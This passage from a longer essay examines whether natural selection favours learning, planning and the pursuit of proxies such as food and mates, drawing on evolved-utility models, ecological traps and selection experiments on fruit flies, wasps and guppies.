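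Suppose a player chooses the first door and, unusually, it leads to the second room, where the player wins. A player who only repeats what worked will tend to choose the first door again, but a player who plans will choose the second door, because it is more likely to lead back to the room where the player won. The task is good for detecting this difference, so one might expect the player who plans to win more.

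Kool and colleagues simulated players that relied on habit, planning or a mixture of the two, with many combinations of learning speed and randomness in their choices. Each game lasted 201 rounds, and the researchers repeated the procedure 1,000 times. Players that planned more earned almost no extra reward, whatever their learning speed and randomness. Two later versions of the task gave much the same result, except that planning had a slight advantage in one of them under certain settings.

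Suppose the best option in one room gives a reward 60 per cent of the time, the best in the other gives one 50 per cent of the time, and each door leads to its usual room 70 per cent of the time. A player who always chooses the door that usually leads to the better room wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 57 per cent of the time, while one who always chooses the other door wins 53 per cent. Even perfect knowledge of the rooms would therefore add only four percentage points to the win rate, and a real player has to estimate probabilities that keep drifting.

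Kool and colleagues then designed a version in which planning did earn more, and people relied on it more without being told to, so they are evidently sensitive to the difference. This implies that, for other animals, a changeable environment favours planning only if the available actions lead to results that differ enough to matter and the animal can predict which action leads to which result.

### Why not a collection of specialists?

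Many evolutionary psychologists doubt that selection would favour a general problem-solver, however variable the environment. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in 1992 that different problems often have different best solutions, so an all-purpose method will solve each problem less efficiently than a specialised one. In their words, "a jack-of-all-trades will necessarily be a master of none". An animal has to find food, avoid predators and choose a mate, and the criteria for a good choice in one of these tasks may be useless in another. On this view, selection should produce specialised mechanisms, each responding to its own cues.

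The psychologists Peter Todd and Gerd Gigerenzer reached a similar conclusion by considering how much time and effort thinking takes. They argued that people often choose well by using "fast and frugal" heuristics, rules of thumb that need little time, information or computation. These rules work because they suit the structure of the environment where people use them.

Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, uses both arguments against the economist Arthur Robson, whose models of evolved utility explain flexible choice as a way to cope with novelty. Robson compared animals that assign a value to each option with animals that inherit a separate rule for every pair of options. With 20 foods, the first kind needs 20 values and the second needs 190 rules, so the advantage of flexible choice seems to grow with the number of options. Vromen objects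 that inherited behaviour need not work by pairs. He also points out that Robson counted the brainpower needed to compare values only once, although an animal has to compare them every time it chooses. Robson also offered no evidence that our ancestors competed with animals that followed such rigid rules.

Vromen's example shows how simple a general strategy can be. An animal with two sources of reward returns to the same one if its last visit was satisfying and otherwise tries the other. It needs to remember only that last visit. Suppose one bush yields a berry on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 40 per cent. An animal that follows the rule will make three-quarters of its visits to the better bush and find a berry 70 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would give 60 per cent, and always visiting the better bush would give 80. The rule therefore achieves half of the possible gain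 over choosing at random, and if the bushes change places, the animal soon starts to favour the other one.

Cosmides and Tooby's objection is a good reason not to expect planning wherever an animal behaves flexibly. It has less force against the claim that selection favours wantlike behaviour, because it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of generality. A mechanism can be general because it serves many different outcomes, or because it reaches one outcome in many different circumstances. The objection applies mainly to the first kind, and wantlike behaviour requires only the second. A digger wasp's memory for her nests, for example, may be useful only for raising larvae, but it helps her raise them wherever the nests are.

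In Dridi and Lehmann's model, each specialised response takes up resources, so an animal that meets far more situations than it can store responses for does better to learn some of them. Vromen concedes that the benefits of a general problem-solver could outweigh its greater drawbacks if an animal faced massive novelty, though he reports that Cosmides, Tooby and Gigerenzer's group think no such device evolved in humans. Comparing hypothetical animals can't establish how much novelty our ancestors faced, which requires evidence about their history.

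Specialisation may also come from how a general mechanism is tuned. Rats readily learn to connect an illness with a taste, but not with a light or a sound. This makes sense because food is far more likely to poison a rat than anything it sees or hears. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats such differences as adjustments to the same associative learning mechanisms. Other adjustments can change how quickly an animal learns and how long it remembers. Selection could then make animals more flexible in small steps, without building a new mechanism for each problem.

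Simulations in *Flexible learning in complex worlds* give some support for this. After the simulated world suddenly became more complex, learners that could adjust how fast they learned made more correct choices than learners with a constant rate. The extra reward was moderate, but possibly enough for this kind of flexibility to evolve. Whether it would be enough in real animals depends on the drawbacks of flexibility, which researchers can only assume in a simulation. Biologists can measure the balance of benefits and drawbacks more directly by letting populations evolve under controlled conditions, as Dunlap and Stephens (2014) did in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*.

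## Why do animals pursue food and mates rather than offspring?

The advantage of general strategies explains why an animal might be good at reaching outcomes, but not which outcomes it pursues, just as a street map can help a driver reach any address in town but doesn't determine which one. Animals seem to seek food and mates for their own sake, and so do people. This is puzzling because selection favours whatever leaves the most offspring, so the ideal animal might be one that wanted only offspring and treated food, warmth and mates as means to that end.

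Several economists have tried to explain this by asking which *utility function* natural selection would produce. A utility function describes what an individual values by giving higher numbers to outcomes the individual prefers.

### Inherited values and local knowledge

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare natural selection to the owner of a firm and the animal to its manager. The owner sets the incentives but leaves daily decisions to the manager, who knows far more about the business. An animal's inherited tastes reflect what worked over far more generations than it could observe itself. For example, ancestors that liked a varied diet left more descendants, who inherited the liking. But only the living animal can see which bush has berries today, so it does best if it inherits what to value and works out for itself how to get it.

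Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, explain that saying selection sets incentives is shorthand for a process in which individuals inherit different utility functions, and the one that leads to the highest expected fitness comes to dominate the population. In their example of a drive-through breakfast, people evolved to like the relief of hunger at the end, but times have changed too quickly for them to have evolved a liking for queuing in a car.

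Robson and Robalino make the idea precise with a model of foraging. An animal divides its time between several foods and chooses where to look for each. If it spends a share π₁ of its time on one food and finds that food at rate p₁ in the place it has chosen, it eats π₁p₁ of it. Its rate of producing offspring is some function λ of the amounts it eats:

offspring rate = λ(π₁p₁, π₂p₂, …)

If the rates of finding food had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed where the animal looks for food and how it divides its time. When the rates change too quickly, the animal does best if λ is its utility function. It then looks for the mix of foods it likes most, which is also the mix that produces the most offspring, without needing to know that food and offspring are connected.

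Suppose a bird eats seeds and insects, and λ is the square root of the seeds plus the square root of the insects, so each extra seed adds less than the last. This year the bird can find seeds at a rate of 0.8 and insects at a rate of 0.2. It does best by spending 80 per cent of its time on seeds and the rest on insects, which gives a λ of √0.64 + √0.04, or 1.0. Next year the two rates swap. A bird that inherited this timetable now gets √0.16 + √0.16, or 0.8, while one that inherited a taste for the two foods that matches λ switches to spending 80 per cent of its time on insects and still gets 1.0.

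### Learning the odds

The bird in this example can see how much food there is. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes a harder case, in which an animal chooses many times between two options with unknown odds, like two slot machines. In Vromen's account of the model, the animal alternates between the options, keeps track of how much more utility one has given than the other, and commits to whichever gets far enough ahead. Robson shows that over a long series of turns, an animal can get the most expected offspring with this method, without ever estimating a probability, provided its utility function reflects how food affects offspring. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, adds that any rule that does as well as possible whatever the odds must produce the same choices as this utility function.

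Suppose one bush yields a berry on 60 per cent of visits and another on 40 per cent. An animal visits them in turn and compares the totals after each pair of visits. If it commits as soon as one bush is a single berry ahead, it picks the better bush 69 per cent of the time. Waiting for a lead of three raises this to 92 per cent, and a lead of five to 98 per cent. A lead of five takes about 48 visits on average, which an animal might make in a few days.

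Real birds can do something similar. Robson cites a 1978 experiment by John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor, in which great tits chose between two options with unknown probabilities of reward. The birds gave up some food in the short run to find out which option was better, and came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum.

Vromen objects that Robson's model takes the utility function for granted. The model explains why an animal that already values food would gain by learning, but not how animals came to value food. He also doubts that our distant ancestors could have kept an accurate running score. Both objections are reasonable, but neither affects the comparison between valuing food and valuing offspring, because animals that value food and animals that value offspring could have the same memory and ability to learn.

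### Why not count offspring?

An animal that valued only offspring could in principle use the same rule, counting young instead of berries, but it would have very few to count. In a population of constant size, each pair leaves two surviving young on average.

Robson and Robalino illustrate the problem with two options. Option A gives one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, an average of 5/3. Option B gives one with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3, an average of 4/3. An animal with no inherited preference tries each option once and commits to the one that gave more. If both options gave the same number, it picks at random.

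| Result of the trials | Probability | What the animal chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A gives two, B gives one | 4/9 | A |
| Both give the same number | 4/9 | A or B, with equal probability |
| A gives one, B gives two | 1/9 | B |

The animal therefore commits to B with probability 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3. After committing, it averages 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9 offspring, or about 1.56. An animal born preferring A averages 5/3, or about 1.67. If this small difference recurred in every generation, the animals born preferring A would have about twice as many descendants after ten generations.

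More trials would help only slowly. An animal that tried each option five times would still commit to B about one time in seven, and many animals die before they have bred ten times. Learning from real offspring is also harder than in the example. The number of young that survive depends on everything their parents ate, fled from and built that year, so a parent could hardly tell which choice made the difference.

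Robson compares the solution to the chess program Deep Blue. The program couldn't calculate every line to the end of the game, so it scored positions by things like the pieces left on the board. Having more pieces has gone along with winning in a great many games, though it doesn't guarantee a win. A taste for food likewise lets an animal benefit from its ancestors' experience long before it has any offspring.

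### Tastes that make up for bad judgement

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reach a similar conclusion from a different problem. Their model concerns an individual that misjudges signals about the risks it faces, rather than one that tries to learn from its offspring. They show that an individual with a perfect understanding of causes and probabilities would leave the most descendants by valuing only descendants. If its judgement is imperfect, it almost always does better by also liking or disliking some actions for themselves.

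In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, put here in terms of food, an animal decides whether to eat. If it eats, its chance of surviving to breed may be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and it knows the chance exactly. If it doesn't eat, its chance is always one in three, but it perceives this as a random number between 0 and 100 per cent. An animal that values only survival eats whenever eating seems safer, and survives half the time. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that it does best if it also values eating itself, a third as much as survival. It then sometimes eats when it shouldn't, but survives 52.5 per cent of the time. With perfect judgement it would survive 55.6 per cent of the time, so the taste for eating recovers a little under half of what bad judgement loses.

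The strength of a taste should therefore depend on the mistakes it corrects, not just on how important the action it encourages is. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people don't need a special liking for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it.

Some fears may have a similar explanation. In a hypothetical swamp, snakes kill a visitor on one crossing in 1,000, and the other crossings are uneventful. A hypothetical mushroom kills two in 1,000 of those who try it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but people who get ill will stop eating it. People who cross the swamp safely have no reason to stop, and someone who keeps crossing has a 63 per cent chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. An inherited fear of snakes is therefore more useful than an inherited fear of mushrooms, because people can't learn to fear the snakes from experience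 until it is too late.

### How much weight should an inherited taste have?

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the individual misreads its own evidence. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, consider an individual that reads its evidence correctly but lacks the information contained in its ancestors' success. In their simplest example, there is one best level of some activity, and fitness falls with the square of the distance from it. Ancestral experience points to a level s, and the individual's own information points to a level t. The best choice is a weighted average:

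x = ws + (1 − w)t

The weight w is the share of the total precision that comes from ancestral experience. Suppose ancestral experience points to four hours of foraging a day, and is three times as precise as an animal's own information, which points to eight. Then w is 3/4 and the best choice is five hours. The animal can't reason from its ancestors' experience because it has no access to it. But it will still choose five hours if it values offspring and also dislikes departing from four strongly enough, even though its own information suggests that eight would produce more offspring.

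This also suggests that an animal should decide mostly for itself when the best choice varies with the situation. Rayo and Robson imagine someone hiking across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous overall because there are so many of them. A strong inherited fear of polar bears does little harm because hikers seldom have a good reason to approach one, but they often have good reasons to cross a river and have to judge each crossing on the spot.

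Inheritance can also affect which fears an animal learns easily. Rayo and Robson cite experiments by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka on monkeys with no inborn fear of snakes. The monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey act fearfully near one, but it was much harder to teach them to fear flowers the same way. This fits the model, since ancestral experience is a better guide to snakes than to flowers.

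These economists mainly wanted to explain human preferences, and the individual in Rayo and Robson's model still cares about offspring as well as about what it does. A cricket probably has no internal state that represents how many young it will have. If it has none, its inherited tastes alone must lead it to reproduce, and the case for valuing food and mates directly is even stronger for crickets than for people. But the models show only that such tastes would be an advantage, not how any real animal came to have them, and specialised mechanisms that respond to a few cues might have much the same effect.

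### Beetles on beer bottles

A *proxy* is something an animal pursues, such as sweetness, that correlated with fitness in its ancestors' environment. Pursuing proxies can greatly reduce an animal's fitness when the environment changes.

In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles in Dongara, Western Australia. Males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females (Crew, *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*). Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted them in all (KUNC, *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name*, 2013). Each stayed until the entomologists removed it. They also saw a male cling to a bottle while ants bit its genitals. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the colour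 of the glass and the light reflected from small bumps on it had attracted the males (*Beetles on the Bottle*, 1983).

Animals make similar mistakes when choosing where to live. Courtois, Garant and colleagues (2021), in *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands*, define an *ecological trap* as a case in which animals prefer a poor habitat although better ones are available. Some aquatic insects, for example, are attracted to roads and buildings that reflect polarised light more strongly than streams do. They lay their eggs there, and the eggs die (*The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*). Red-backed shrikes in north-west Europe prefer open areas created by farming to nearby forests, although they breed less successfully in the open (*Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*).

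The presence of other members of its species can also mislead an animal. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* describes young reef fish that settle on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species are there. The presence of adults was presumably a good sign when the adults lived on healthy coral.

Animals rely on such cues because they often can't measure what matters. A migratory bird has little time to choose a nesting site, which has to be good weeks later, when there are chicks to feed. *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* lists vegetation, food, shelter from predators and the presence of other birds among the cues that can guide the choice. Like Robson and Robalino's animal, the bird has to choose before it can see how many offspring each option produces.

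Learning can free animals from some traps. A bird that loses its brood at one site can try another next year. But *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps leave no chance to learn, because the animal makes the choice only once in its life. Staying after a success and moving after a failure is a way of learning from results, but it too evolved in earlier conditions and, as the paper's title suggests, may work badly in new ones.

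### Sex without offspring

Contraception also separates a proxy from fitness. The beetle on the bottle may have been fooled, but people who use contraception generally know that the sex they are having is unlikely to lead to a child.

Contraceptive use is better evidence of what an individual values than the beetles' behaviour, because it resembles a contingency test, in which an action stops affecting the outcome. The beetles could not know that mating with a bottle would never produce young, so their behaviour can't show whether they wanted young. People using contraceptives know that they are unlikely to conceive, and they would lose interest in sex if they wanted it only as a means to offspring. Many of them also want children, but they value sex and children separately.

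Rayo and Robson mention contraception as one reason inherited tastes may no longer lead to the most offspring. They also cite the demographic transition, in which incomes rose while fertility fell, as evidence that people give up expected offspring for other things. A falling birth rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because parents with fewer children may raise them better and have more grandchildren. Contraception can help with this by spacing births. But at least some couples who choose to have no children are almost certainly lowering their fitness.

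General strategies can widen the gap between pursuing mates and producing offspring. An animal with a fixed courtship routine will waste it only if it happens to meet something it mistakes for a mate, such as a beer bottle. People used the same abilities that help them find food in unfamiliar places to work out how to have sex without producing offspring.

### Executing adaptations

Schulz (2014) reports that some scholars see a close connection between fitness and utility. Roughly, they think biological and economic success both involve maximising basically the same quantity. Tooby and Cosmides argue instead that organisms are better described as adaptation-executers than as fitness-maximisers. On this view, an animal does what its inherited mechanisms lead it to do. Those mechanisms exist because they raised its ancestors' fitness, but the animal doesn't need any way of checking whether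 they still do.

An animal can execute adaptations without following a fixed routine. A rat that learns a maze and takes a new way round to reach food is executing adaptations, including those that make it value food and let it learn the maze. It can be highly flexible about how to get food without being able to consider whether food is still worth getting. The disagreement with Schulz's scholars is therefore about what an animal pursues, and it is compatible with any amount of wantlike behaviour. Fitness and utility will give similar rankings in conditions like those in which the utility evolved, but may give very different ones elsewhere.

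The evolutionary argument is that general strategies left more offspring in the environments where they evolved. Ecological traps don't count against this, because it doesn't require that animals pursue fitness itself or that their strategies work everywhere. Combined with the economists' models, the argument implies that animals will cope fairly well when only the means to a proxy change, and badly when the proxy is no longer correlated with fitness. The bird that eats seeds and insects copes when insects become more common, but it would do badly if someone scattered plastic seeds that looked and tasted right.

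This defence can become too easy, because one could explain away every failure of a general strategy by saying that the environment had changed. Biologists therefore need evidence that a cue was once reliable and recently stopped being so. The roads are a fairly good case, because before people built them, a surface that strongly reflected polarised light was probably water. Many other cases are less clear. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* reports that researchers have focused more on documenting traps than on finding the sensory or cognitive mechanisms behind them, and without the mechanism it is hard to be sure what the proxy was.

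The argument would have a serious problem if animals often preferred the worse of two options in surroundings that had not changed for many generations, because selection should have weakened such preferences. Selection should also weaken insects' attraction to roads if some individuals inherit a weaker attraction and lose fewer eggs as a result. But natural selection is often too slow to keep up with changes that people cause, and a population caught in a trap may die out first.

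## Has selection been observed to favour learning and problem-solving?

Natural selection can change fruit flies quickly enough for researchers to observe it. A fly can breed when it is two weeks old, so researchers can follow 50 generations in about two years. Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015), in *Experimental Evolution and Economics*, distinguish two kinds of selection experiment. In artificial selection, the experimenter chooses which animals breed, for example the birds with the largest beaks. In experimental evolution, the experimenter designs an environment, perhaps one with only large seeds, and the animals that do best in it leave the most young. Experimental evolution is the better test of whether an ability is worth having, because both the benefits and the drawbacks of the ability affect how many young an animal leaves.

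### Flies that learned where to lay

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept eight experimental and eight control populations of 150 flies each, all descended from flies caught in Basel. In every generation, the flies could lay eggs on two jellies, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice, during three periods of three hours. In the first period, one of the experimental flies' jellies contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The researchers then supplied fresh jellies without quinine. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last period on the jelly flavour that had not contained quinine. The control flies went through the same procedure but were never exposed to quinine.

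The bitter fruit was pineapple in odd-numbered generations and orange in even-numbered ones. An inborn liking for orange would have helped a fly in one generation and harmed its offspring in the next, but a fly that remembered which fruit had tasted bitter would have done well in both. A fly could also have left more descendants by laying more eggs on both fruits, but the number of eggs did not change over the generations.

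At first, the quinine had no detectable effect on where the flies laid their eggs once it was gone. From about generation 15, the experimental populations consistently avoided the fruit that had been bitter hours earlier. In a later test they did the same with apple and tomato, which the researchers had never used for selection.

Mery's doctoral thesis, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), which includes this study and its sequels, describes how the evolved flies differed from the controls. A single 45-minute exposure to a bitter fruit changed where the evolved flies laid their eggs, while the control flies needed three or five exposures. After seven exposures the two kinds of fly behaved almost identically, so the controls could learn the task, but more slowly. The controls also forgot sooner, showing no detectable effect two hours after training,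 while the evolved flies still avoided the fruit after three hours.

Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23 better learning would give the evolved flies a 15 per cent advantage in geometric mean fitness, the relevant measure when conditions change for a whole generation at once. A modest change in behaviour is enough to produce such an advantage. Untrained flies laid about 58 per cent of their eggs on orange and 42 per cent on pineapple, which gives a geometric mean of about 49 per cent on the right fruit. A fly that laid 64 per cent on orange when orange was right, and 50 per cent on pineapple when pineapple was right, would have a geometric mean of about 57 per cent, which is roughly 15 per cent higher.

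This is direct evidence that selection can favour a small improvement in learning, even before the flies are good at the task. Yudkowsky and Soares supported that premise only with the size of a mouse's brain. However, the researchers built an environment in which learning was useful, so the experiment doesn't show how common such environments are in nature. Most of the improvement came within the first 20 generations. Progress slowed after an insecticide accident shrank some of the populations, probably because they had lost genetic variation. Selection improved an ability that the flies already had, and nothing in the results suggests that they had begun to plan.

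### The price of learning faster

Fruit fly larvae often grow up crowded on a small piece of fruit. To test how well larvae from the fast-learning populations competed, Mery put ten eggs from a fast-learning or control population in a vial with ten eggs from a white-eyed laboratory strain, then counted the adults with each eye colour. With 125 milligrams of yeast to eat, larvae from the fast-learning populations did as well as the controls. With 50 or 25 milligrams, they did worse. Crossing the populations with one another made no difference, so inbreeding did not cause the disadvantage. The larvae had this disadvantage whether or not they would use their better learning as adults.

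Using the ability to learn also had drawbacks. Flies that were given a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than flies kept in similar conditions with nothing to learn, and their learning deteriorated.

The larvae's weaker ability to compete for food may help explain why the Basel flies had not already evolved to learn faster. During the selection experiment, the researchers raised 250 eggs on 21 millilitres of food, a density that Mery elsewhere calls low, so weak competitors probably suffered little. On crowded fruit, the harm to the larvae might have outweighed the benefit of faster learning to the mothers. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* gives three possible reasons why most animals learn only moderately well: selection may not favour better learning, the population may lack the genetic variation for it, or its disadvantages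 may exceed its benefits. A lack of variation can't explain why the Basel flies had not already improved, because they did so within 15 generations in the experiment. In *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, Kawecki suggests that trade-offs are one reason why fruit flies still have the potential to evolve better learning.

Learning also seems to trade off against lifespan. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies from populations selected for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well when young, and flies selected for learning died sooner. In a species of roundworm, males from lines selected for learning about smells were less active and survived less well, but fathered more offspring, according to *The quick are the dead*. As with *Antechinus*, survival alone would have been a misleading measure of the males' reproductive success.

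Better learning does not always bring such large disadvantages. In *Nasonia vitripennis*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, researchers trained females to associate yellow or blue with hosts, tested them a day later, and bred only from those that chose the right colour. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports that all four selected lines learned better within ten generations. *What are the costs of learning?* then compared these wasps with controls and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves or number of eggs. But when the selection stopped, learning gradually fell back towards its old level, which suggests that better learning had a small disadvantage that the measurements missed.

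Selection on a learning test can also fail to improve learning. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* (2025), fruit flies selected for their performance in a Y-shaped maze became no better at learning or remembering, although their climbing changed.

### When experience misleads

Stephens's model implies that learning should evolve only under some kinds of change. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested this in populations of fruit flies over 30 generations. They varied how often the same choice remained best from one generation to the next and how reliably a fly's own experience indicated the best choice.

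Suppose one fruit is best in 70 per cent of generations, and a bitter taste correctly identifies the worse fruit 90 per cent of the time. A fly that learns from the taste will choose correctly more often than one with an inborn preference for that fruit. If the percentages are swapped, the fly with the inborn preference will do better, because the learner will often abandon the better fruit. The flies evolved much as this reasoning predicts, with some patterns of change favouring learning and others selecting against it.

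Reliability also affected what the flies learned about. In their 2014 experiment, Dunlap and Stephens paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or a smell for dozens of generations. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what newborn animals already know, explains that the flies became better at learning the kind of association that had been reliable for their ancestors. The result resembles the rat's readiness to connect illness with taste, and is direct evidence that selection can change which associations animals learn readily. Dunlap's laboratory later studied the costs and genetics of learning in some of its evolved populations, but Cognition on the Wing's *Experimental evolution of cognition* reports that it lost them when it had to shut during the pandemic.

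Mery also ran an experiment in which the same fruit was always the right one. Learning improved there too, which fits the theory less well, because a fixed preference should have been enough. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) examined how learning affected the evolution of inborn preferences. Learning can speed it up by widening the differences in reproductive success between flies with stronger and weaker preferences, or slow it down by letting all of them choose well. Perhaps a reliable fixed preference would have made learning unnecessary after many more generations, but until one evolves, learning can be useful even in an environment that doesn't change.

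### Guppies with bigger brains

The fly experiments selected for learning, whereas Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, selected on brain size. Because a guppy's brain can be weighed only after its death, the researchers let each pair produce at least two broods before killing the parents. They then bred from the offspring of the parents whose brains were largest or smallest for their body length. The experiment began with 75 pairs in each of three replicates and produced three large-brained and three small-brained lines (*The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*).

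After two generations, the brains of the two kinds of guppy differed in size by 9 per cent. Large-brained females were better at learning to tell different numbers of symbols apart to get food. Bushwick reports in *Bigger Brains Come at a Cost* that the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. This fits the expensive-tissue hypothesis that an animal has to save energy elsewhere to run a larger brain.

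The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the females' results showed better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Better eyesight could also explain the results, since the fish had to look at symbols. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* tested this after the difference in brain size had grown to 13.6 per cent in the fourth generation, and found that the large-brained fish could not see any better.

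Because the researchers chose the parents by brain size, these results show what a larger brain does for a guppy, but not whether natural selection would favour one. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports a more direct test of that. Researchers put guppies from the large- and small-brained lines into six artificial streams with pike cichlids, which eat guppies in the wild, and counted the survivors for five months. Large-brained females had 13.5 per cent higher survival than small-brained ones, but brain size made no detectable difference to male survival. The large-brained males were more colourful, which may have made them easier for a predator to see.

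If only survival and number of offspring mattered, a 13.5 per cent gain in survival would make up for having up to about 12 per cent fewer young. Selection could therefore favour larger or smaller brains depending on the number of predators. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who co-developed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and wanted to see similar work in mammals such as mice. A mouse experiment would also be a better test of Yudkowsky and Soares's example.

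### Food behind a clear wall

Biologists cannot repeat millions of years of evolution in a laboratory, so they also compare living species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes tests of 567 animals from 36 species, which Evan MacLean and colleagues published in 2014. In one test, an animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then used a transparent cylinder, so the animal could see the food straight ahead but still had to go round to the end, as James's frog has to go round the rim of the jar. In the other test, the food was always in one place until the experimenters moved it while the animal watched. An animal failed if it searched the old place.

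Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume predicted success better than brain size relative to body size. Species that ate a wider range of foods also tended to do better, but social group size was not a strong predictor.

*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* soon complicated this by reporting that three species of the crow family did about as well on the cylinder task as great apes, whose brains are many times larger. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports good results from an even smaller songbird. Some researchers suggested that the number of neurons in the forebrain matters more than its volume, since birds have densely packed neurons. But parrots also have many forebrain neurons, and in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* four species did much worse than the crows, though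 they improved markedly with practice. Parrots are good at waiting for a larger reward, so the cylinder task may be a poor measure of self-control.

The results of the other test are even less certain. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalysed MacLean's results and found that monkeys and apes were the only group to choose the right place clearly more often than chance. It concludes that this kind of self-control is unique to them. However, the analysis included 14 species of monkeys and apes but only three birds and one rodent, so the lack of better-than-chance results in those two groups is weak evidence about birds or rodents in general.

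### Why a correlation is not enough

Even a strong correlation between brain size and problem-solving would not show that selection enlarged brains because they solved problems. Related species inherit many traits together. If the common ancestor of the great apes had a large brain and was good at reaching round barriers, its descendants could all have both traits without selection having favoured the combination again. Statistical methods can allow for shared ancestry, but the larger brain may still have come first. A species might have evolved it for its senses or muscles, as the mouse may have done, then used it for other problems. Mery makes the general point that researchers who compare species study a pattern and not the process that produced it.

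The same difficulty affects some of the best evidence from the wild. In 2005 the ecologist Daniel Sol and colleagues compared more than 600 cases in which people had released birds outside their native range. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, and the analysis suggested that this was because they were readier to try new ways of feeding. Two years later Sol and colleagues reported that larger-brained birds also tend to have lower mortality in their normal habitats.

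We would expect this if flexible behaviour helps animals in unfamiliar conditions. The introductions are close to a natural experiment because people, not the birds, chose the destinations, though people didn't choose the species at random. The link with mortality could also run in either direction, since long-lived birds have more time to benefit from what they learn.

Animals can also succeed in a new place for reasons unrelated to learning. *Introduced Drosophila subobscura populations perform better than native populations* compared fruit flies from Europe with flies of the same species that had invaded Chile. Females had 12 hours to learn which of two media, flavoured with banana or strawberry, contained quinine. The invaders did better overall only because they laid more eggs, and they were no better at learning. Counting surviving offspring alone would not have revealed the reason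 for their advantage.

*Risk-sensitive learning is a winning strategy for leading an urban invasion* (2024) examined learning in great-tailed grackles, blackbirds that have spread through American cities. Males, which seem to lead the spread, adjusted faster than females when the researchers switched the location of food. The researchers then simulated populations of 300 birds that each made 1,000 choices, and let learning evolve in environments that differed in how often the best choice changed and how often a good choice went unrewarded by chance. The males' cautious style of learning did well where good choices stayed good but were not always rewarded, conditions that the researchers thought typical of cities. The simulation matches the real birds' behaviour, but nobody has yet shown that male grackles evolved this way because of cities.

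### Are other animals one more kind of obstacle?

Many biologists think the hardest problems that large-brained animals face come from one another. On this view, known as the social brain hypothesis, an animal benefits from keeping track of rivals, allies and relatives and predicting what they will do. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates need intelligence mainly to deal with companions who are also trying to get their way. Robin Dunbar later found that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain. But in 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. MacLean's results also favoured diet.

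A fly experiment by Brian Hollis and Kawecki provides evidence that these comparisons can't. For more than 100 generations, males in some populations had to compete for females, while each male in the others lived with a single female and had no rivals. The researchers then put males in a vial with one receptive female and five unreceptive ones. The New York Times (2014) reports that males from the competitive populations quickly concentrated on the receptive female, while the others wasted time courting females that rejected them. With a single receptive female, both kinds of male mated equally fast. The males without rivals had also become worse at learning to avoid a smell, so the loss was not confined to courtship.

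Competitors can therefore count as obstacles in Yudkowsky and Soares's evolutionary argument, which applies whether storms or rivals make an old routine fail. They also make it easier to satisfy the argument's premise that environments vary. Even if food grows in the same place every year, a rival can arrive first, hide it or learn to get around the animal's routine.

Rivals evolve too, unlike obstacles such as fallen trees. If every male becomes better at finding receptive females, the average male gains no extra matings, but a male that falls behind loses some. Selection could therefore keep favouring larger brains without making the species any better at surviving. Companions can also help an animal achieve what it could not alone, as when several hunters surround their prey. The benefit then comes from coordinating with others, which is a different skill from competing with them.

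### Doing without

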